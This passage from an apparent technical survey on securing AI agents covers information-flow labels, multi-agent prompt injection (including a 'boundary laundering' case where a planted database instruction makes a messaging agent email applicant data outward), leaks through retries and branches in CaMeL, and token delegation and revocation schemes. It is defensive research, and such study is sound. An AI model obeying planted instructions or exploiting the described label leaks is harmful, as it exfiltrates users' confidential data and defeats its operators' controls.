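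Fides can also relax its rules for answers too short to carry an instruction. A choice among n options conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one. That can still be enough to make an agent release a confidential draft. Costa and colleagues didn't use this relaxation in their AgentDojo tests.

### Planning to avoid approvals

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of Fides to avoid blocked actions. Its planner receives the label of its own conversation and the rules for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, or open the variable without asking if no consequential action will follow.

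If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes that one decision more important, because the endorsement also covers any of the ten jobs that an attacker has planted.

The table below shows the AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column gives each agent's average number of approvals per completed task.

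| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed less than a fifth of the approvals Fides did and completed slightly more tasks. But the benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals to Fides's 7.8 and completed fewer tasks without approval. Planning also uses more text. On office tasks with o4-mini, Prudentia's average input was about 32,400 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 9,800 for Fides.

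Kolluri and colleagues say that no attack can succeed in this set-up, but they assume that a person would reject any harmful action they were asked to approve. That assumption is optimistic, because people approve many dangerous requests in practice. Fewer prompts should at least make it easier to read each one.

Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left one out because whether private data may be released depends heavily on the situation, so the user must approve each release.

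### Across tasks, web pages and agents

Labels protect data only as far as the software carries them. According to Zhou and Zhang, the GAAP system keeps its history of disclosures from one task to the next. Another system, SPIDES, carries secrecy and trust labels from the elements of a web page to checks on the agent's typing and clicking.

Kolluri and colleagues tested labelled web pages on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They treated the sites' own buttons as trusted and hid users' posts in variables. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for this method because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading any untrusted text.

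Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to its program to send the email.

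Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and variables that it can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags. In the supplier report, "check the figures" would be the instruction and the draft would be a variable.

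They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though other tests have found attacks that work on every frontier model. All the runs had CaMeL's data policies switched off, so they measure only how well CaMeL protects the agents' plans.

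On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures on the two benchmarks happened because an agent committed to a plan before seeing data that called for another step. The design also assumes that each agent takes instructions from only one other agent, which rules out groups whose members talk freely.

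### When a summary mixes its sources

A language model can blend twenty documents into one paragraph, and nobody can reliably tell which document shaped which sentence. The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, has exact rules for labels that avoid the need to trace this mixing. A conversation carries the join of the labels of everything sent to the model, and the model's reply inherits that label. If confidential salaries were sent to the model, the whole reply is confidential, even if it only mentions the canteen.

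A program can avoid unnecessary restrictions by controlling what enters each conversation. It can ask a side question in a temporary copy, or clear the conversation and start again. A canteen post written in a conversation that never contained the salaries stays public. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. The new reply can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't receive the other messages.

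Garby and colleagues used a proof-checking program, Lean, to verify that labels in their language prevent leaks. Take two runs that differ only in confidential data. An outsider should see each possible output with the same probability in both, apart from differences caused by runs that don't finish. Let Δ be the distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that each run fails to finish. Then

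Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If both runs always finish, the outsider learns nothing. But a failed label check stops a run, and whether the run stops can depend on the secret. If one salary never stops the program and another stops it half the time, Δ can be as high as 0.25. Repeated retries could turn this small leak into a large one. Garby and colleagues found such a weakness in CaMeL, whose retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the labels.

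They found a second leak in how CaMeL handles choices. Suppose a program sets `rich` to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret, although its value reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. The proof for Fides excludes leaks through choices because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing them would block too much useful work. LLMbda's proof covers leaks through choices, as well as code that the model writes during the task.

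The proof assumes the labels are correct, so the guarantee doesn't protect a confidential record that someone has marked as public. Once a program uses endorsement, the guarantee covers only secrecy, so untrusted text may influence what the agent does.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 harmless banking runs with GPT-5.2 and its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its own checks on. Across three models and 1,296 runs, two attacks succeeded. Randori's planner may endorse data in the programs it writes, so the proof doesn't rule out such attacks. Removing endorsement reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

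## Passing authority to other agents and enterprise services

The reviewing agent can't open the draft supplier report until somebody gives it permission, and the mail service needs to identify on whose behalf a message arrives. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in such a task in five layers: the user, the operator (the organisation that sets up and runs the agent), the main agent, its helper agents, and the tools and services. Authority should start with the user and never increase as it passes down the layers.

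The operator's place in the chain is easy to forget. An employee may ask for something the employer prohibits, and the employer may offer a tool that this particular employee has no right to use. In the supplier report, the links look like this:

| Link | What passes along it | Whose rights apply |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | The task and its grant | The employee's, within the company's rules |
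| Assistant to reviewing agent | Read access to the draft | The assistant's grant, narrowed further |
| Assistant to mail service | One message to Alice | The employee's right to write to her, as limited by the grant |
| Mail service to a virus scanner | A copy of the attachment | The mail service's own account with the scanner, if the company allows the disclosure |

### Whose account the agent uses

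At the first link, the assistant can act as the employee, act under its own account, or use only the rights that the employee and that account share. Suppose the employee can open the supplier records and the team's pay file. The assistant also works for the legal department, so its own account can open the supplier records and the contract archive.

| | Acts as the employee | Uses its own account | Has only the rights both hold |
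|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team's pay file | Yes | No | No |
| Contract archive | No | Yes | No |

When the assistant acts as the employee, one planted instruction can expose the pay file. When it uses its own account, it can become a confused deputy, because the employee could ask it to read out contracts that the employee isn't allowed to open. The third arrangement prevents both problems and still gives the assistant access to everything the report needs.

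Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes Cloudflare's version of the third arrangement, which adds the task as another limit:

ceiling = rights in the task template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights

The template is a list of permissions that someone at the company approves once for a type of task. Company rules and each resource owner's rules can then narrow the resulting permissions further.

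This works when an agent serves one person at a time. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution for an agent in a shared channel. If one member may see revenue data and another may not, an answer based on that data leaks it to the second member. Limiting the agent to what every member may see is safe but makes it less useful to the first member. The agent can also cause the same leak later by reusing an answer it saved for one member when it replies to another. Running a separate task for each person avoids the problem, but the agent then loses the shared context that made it worth having in the channel.

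### Tokens for outside services

For tool servers that agents reach over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the current rules and builds them on OAuth tokens:

1. The agent's software contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses and can list the scopes it requires, such as `files:read`.
2. The software sends the user to an authorization server and names the tool server it wants to use.
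3. The user agrees, and the authorization server issues a token for that tool server.
4. The software attaches the token to every request, and the tool server checks that the token is meant for it.

These rules are optional. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the agent directly are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead.

A tool server that calls another service must not forward the token it received. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Otherwise an attacker could use a token issued for one service at another.

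If a later call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can name the missing scope and the software can request a new token. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks may require more privileges as new information turns up. Under the rules, the software should also request the old scopes so that the agent keeps access it still needs. The disadvantage is that an agent on a long task tends to accumulate permissions from steps it has already finished.

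MCP's authorization rules don't make OAuth scopes any less coarse either. Silverlock points out that the rules set no limits on individual tools or their arguments, so the mail server or the software running the agent still has to check an email's recipient.

Basic OAuth covers one handover, from a user to a program. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* warns that people who need more end up pasting their own token into an agent's prompt. The agent then impersonates them, which makes the audit trail worse. Token exchange, a standard extension, handles longer chains. The assistant trades its token for another that names the current actor and, nested inside, the earlier actors. The token for the review could record that the reviewing agent is acting, that it received the job from the assistant, and that both work for the employee. The authorization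 server's policy still determines whether the new token carries fewer rights than the old one.

Someone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A second extension, DPoP, ties the token to a key held by the software around the model, which must prove with each request that it has the key. According to Silverlock, the proof covers the URL and the type of request but not the contents. The proof would still be valid if somebody replaced Alice's address in the contents with another, so the software must check the finished request and send it unchanged.

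### Narrowing a token for the review

A macaroon is a type of token introduced in 2014. Its holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. The receiver cannot remove these caveats, so it can hold less authority than the giver but never more. This property is called attenuation.

The protection comes from a chain of signatures. HMAC is a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a signature from which nobody can practically recover the key. Let k be a secret known only to the company's file service, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the caveats:

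s₀ = HMAC(k, token's identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)

For the review, the steps are as follows:

1. The file service gives the assistant a macaroon for reading and writing the report file, with the signature s₀.
2. The assistant adds three caveats: "read only", "expires in ten minutes" and "only the reviewing agent may use this".
3. It sends the reviewing agent the token's identifier, the caveats and s₃, but keeps the earlier signatures.
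4. The reviewing agent presents these to the file service and proves its identity.
5. The service recalculates the chain from k. If the result matches s₃, it checks the request against every caveat and opens the draft for reading.

If the reviewing agent deletes "read only", the signature no longer matches. To calculate a new one, the agent would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₃. It can still add its own caveat before passing the token to another helper.

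Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with a step that selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task. Given "check the figures in the draft", this step should select read access to the draft, and the macaroon then prevents later agents from widening that access. The selection step deserves less trust than the macaroon. If the step selected the whole Reports folder by mistake, the signatures would still be valid and the reviewing agent could open every report in the folder.

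*AGENTCAP* (2026) spells out the conditions for passing on a token. Writing the new token's values with a prime, it requires

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

At each handover, the action a and resource r stay the same, the call budget b can't rise, and the expiry time e can't move later. The number of further handovers allowed, d, must fall, so the chain has to end. Because the action can't change, the assistant could give the reviewing agent a read-only token only if it already held one.

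*AGENTCAP* and macaroons let a service verify a token's claims without asking the issuer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead describes a broker that handles every handover and tool call. The broker, a program of about 160 lines, issues a narrower token each time and checks it outside the model. In a test of four attacks, including a stolen token and a compromised helper, the broker blocked all four, and all four succeeded without it. Four cases can only show that the mechanism works as designed, but the program's length suggests that narrowing tokens this way takes little code.

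Attenuation limits only the authority that is passed to an agent. If the reviewing agent already has its own mail account, a read-only token for the draft doesn't stop it from emailing the draft to somebody. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that doesn't check the content or quantity of what agents send cannot prevent leaks to a permitted recipient outside the system. Alice is such a recipient, so the company also needs the checks on data described in the previous section, however narrow the assistant's token is.

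### Two helpers and one purchase

*AGENTCAP*'s budget condition compares each new token with the token it came from, so by itself it would allow an assistant with a budget of one to create two tokens that each have a budget of one.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the danger with an agent that may buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. A shared count of what remains doesn't help if both agents can read it before either changes it:

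| Moment | First agent | Second agent | True number left to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the count and finds 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | Checks the count and finds 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Buys the item | | 0 |
| 4 | | Buys another | −1 |

The remedy is to make agents reserve from a common allowance before they buy. For a quantity q, the software that keeps the count does this:

if remaining ≥ q, set remaining to remaining − q; otherwise refuse

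It has to do the check and the subtraction as one indivisible step, finishing with the first agent before it handles the second. The first agent then reserves the only item, and the second gets a refusal before it contacts the shop.

A company could also divide the allowance in advance, so that the helpers' budgets add up to no more than the original. This is simpler and needs no shared record, but it wastes whatever a helper leaves unspent. The company also can't split an allowance of one item between two helpers when either might find the item.

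A timeout leaves it unclear whether the first agent has bought the item. Releasing the reservation could lead to a second purchase, while holding it forever could leave the user without the item. Zhou and Zhang would keep the reservation until the shop confirms what happened. The record should also name the grant that authorised the purchase, so that nobody retries under a grant the user has since withdrawn.

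### What withdrawing a grant can stop

The effect of withdrawing a grant depends on how far the work has got. If the employee cancels the supplier report halfway through, the result could be any of these:

| Stage | Effect of withdrawing the grant |
|---|---|
| The assistant has not opened a record | It can't open the record |
| The assistant has copied the record into the draft | It can't open the record again, but the draft still contains the data |
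| The email is waiting in a queue | The email stops only if the mail service cancels it or checks the grant again |
| The mail service has not replied | The assistant can't retry, but the first attempt may have succeeded |
| Alice has the email | None |

The software also has to find every agent that received authority through the grant, which is hard when agents share helpers. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents as a graph in which each arrow, or edge, is one delegation. They assume that an agent may act as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. If G is the graph and e the withdrawn edge, the agents that should lose their authority are

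T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "without". The rule removes exactly those agents that could be reached only through the withdrawn edge.

Suppose a report assistant and an invoice assistant each authorise a reviewing agent to read the same price list, and the reviewing agent passes this permission to a calculator agent. If the report assistant withdraws its delegation, the reviewing and calculator agents still have permission through the invoice assistant. Software that cancels every permission downstream of the withdrawn delegation would cut off both agents and interrupt the invoice work. The reviewing agent should, however, lose access to the supplier report, because only the report assistant gave it that access.

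The opposite mistake happens across company boundaries. If the calculator agent belongs to another firm and the only path to it was through the withdrawn delegation, a search limited to the employee's company would miss the agent and leave its access in place.

Software needs to calculate the effect of two simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing either assistant's delegation alone removes no agents, but withdrawing both leaves no path to the helpers. Software that calculates the two withdrawals separately and combines the results therefore fails to remove the helpers. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals the researchers sampled.

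The researchers also replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In 320 of these, a shared agent had another valid path. VERA's rule preserved it every time, while cancelling everything below the edge never did. Searching only within one company failed in all 880 cases where the authority crossed a boundary. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and the researchers set up the workloads themselves, so the results confirm that the program is correct but don't show how often a company would have the problem.

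VERA's rule doesn't suit a payment that needs two approvals, since losing either one should stop the payment. The system also leaves open how quickly news of a withdrawal spreads. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the operations that can slip through in the meantime:

v × (TTL + δ)

where v is the number of operations per second, TTL is how long a service trusts an earlier check, and δ is the time the news takes to arrive. An agent that makes two calls a second, with a five-minute TTL and a ten-second delay, could make 620 calls after the employee has withdrawn the grant. Short-lived tokens reduce this number, but they don't bring it to zero.

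### How companies manage agents' rights in 2026

Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. The agent's roles should match small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. The identity lasts as long as the agent does, but extra rights should last only for the workflow that needs them. Each service should check the agent's role and scope on every call and not assume that the main agent has already done so.

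In the guidance's example of how this goes wrong, a team gives an agent a broad read role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and adds a broad write role without reconsidering the first one. The agent ends up with a combination of access that nobody decided it should have.

Microsoft has begun to build task-based access into Entra, its identity management service. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a preview that gives an agent only the permissions an approved task requires, and only for as long as the task needs them. The preview also helps administrators find agents that have more access to connected business applications than they use. Nair gives no measurements, so we don't yet know how well the preview identifies what a task needs.

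Cloudflare's model is stricter about changes during a task. Microsoft's guidance allows an agent's rights to increase temporarily, and MCP's rules let software request more scopes as it runs. In Silverlock's design, the limit on access can only be lowered once the task has begun, and not even a person can raise it. Work that needs more access has to start as a new task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start, it also has permission to contact the processor's support desk. When the agent fetches the report, the software withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has blocked access to the support desk. The agent then reads an instruction planted in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case, and the software blocks the action. The agent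 can still post its summary because the summary goes to a fixed channel, in a format that allows numbers and a status but no free text.

This order seems better, because a person who approves extra access mid-task may be answering a request that an attacker planted. It suits the nightly comparison more than the supplier report, though. For the report, the company would have to leave the route to Alice open, and a fixed format could not protect most of its text, which is ordinary prose. Silverlock presents a design but no test results.

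Surveys suggest that many companies are still far from either approach. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes. The 70% is the share of organisations that let AI make any such decisions, not the share of agents' actions that go unapproved.

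The answers also depend on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of the same respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems use their data, compared with the 49% who could audit every action. Only a quarter named an explicit list of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Illumio sells products for containing security breaches, so it has an interest in these findings.

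Other surveys have similar findings. In *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, and 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% said their organisation can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. All these figures are people's impressions of their own organisations, but the last is unsurprising where agents work under their users' accounts.

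### Rights that combine across a company's agents

A company may approve each agent's rights separately and still not know what its agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for dangerous combinations before deployment.

The method places all the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and files and services at the bottom. The distance between two actions on different resources u and v is

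d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two ordinary files in different departments are 0.5 apart, because only the whole company contains both. Two ordinary files directly within one department are 0.125 apart, or 0.25 if they are of the highest sensitivity. Sensitivity can therefore never put two resources in the same department farther apart than two in different departments.

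The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. The largest distance between the actions involved must also reach a threshold the company chooses.

Suppose the assistant saves the supplier report in a purchasing folder, and a payments agent reads both that folder and the finance department's bank details. With a threshold of 0.5, the method draws an arrow from the assistant to the payments agent. It then counts the payments agent's powers as part of the assistant's "effective autonomy", even though the assistant has no right to pay anyone. The warning is sensible because a false account number in the report could end up in a payment. The company could have a person check the account number or remove the payments agent's access to the folder.

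Parisel looks for three patterns in these graphs: agents that combine approval powers, agents that can influence another agent's decision, and agents that combine capabilities from separate parts of the company. Bounded Agents blocks such combinations as they occur, whereas a company can use Parisel's analysis to work out where to put such checks.

An arrow means only that influence is possible, not that any data has flowed. The method treats every message channel as two-way, because a helper's reply can carry a planted instruction back. This is prudent, but where agents can message each other freely, it may connect too many of them for the result to be of much use. The distance measure ignores what an action does, so the distance between reading a file and overwriting it is zero. Parisel offers a worked illustration but no trial in a real company, and the method depends heavily on a threshold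 that someone has to choose by judgement.

### Who answers for the action

Suppose Alice receives the suppliers' bank details. The employee asked for the report, the assistant attached it, the reviewing agent approved it, and the company allowed all of this. None of the software can take responsibility, so the chain of responsibility has to lead back to a person.

Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent accountable, not the vendor. He would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits and how quickly someone can stop it. He adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. This is a security vendor's reading of the law, but it fits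 Microsoft's advice that every agent should have a named owner.

To work out what happened in a particular case, the company needs logs as well as a named owner. Microsoft recommends that logs record the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time, and an identifier that connects the entries across services. With those fields, the company could tell whether the employee had approved the attachment or the assistant had exceeded its grant.

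The record of delegation would not show why the assistant included the bank details, so Surapani and colleagues keep a second record of where content came from and where it went. If a line planted in a supplier's record had caused the assistant to include them, the delegation record would show only valid permissions from the employee to the mail service, while the second record would lead to the supplier.
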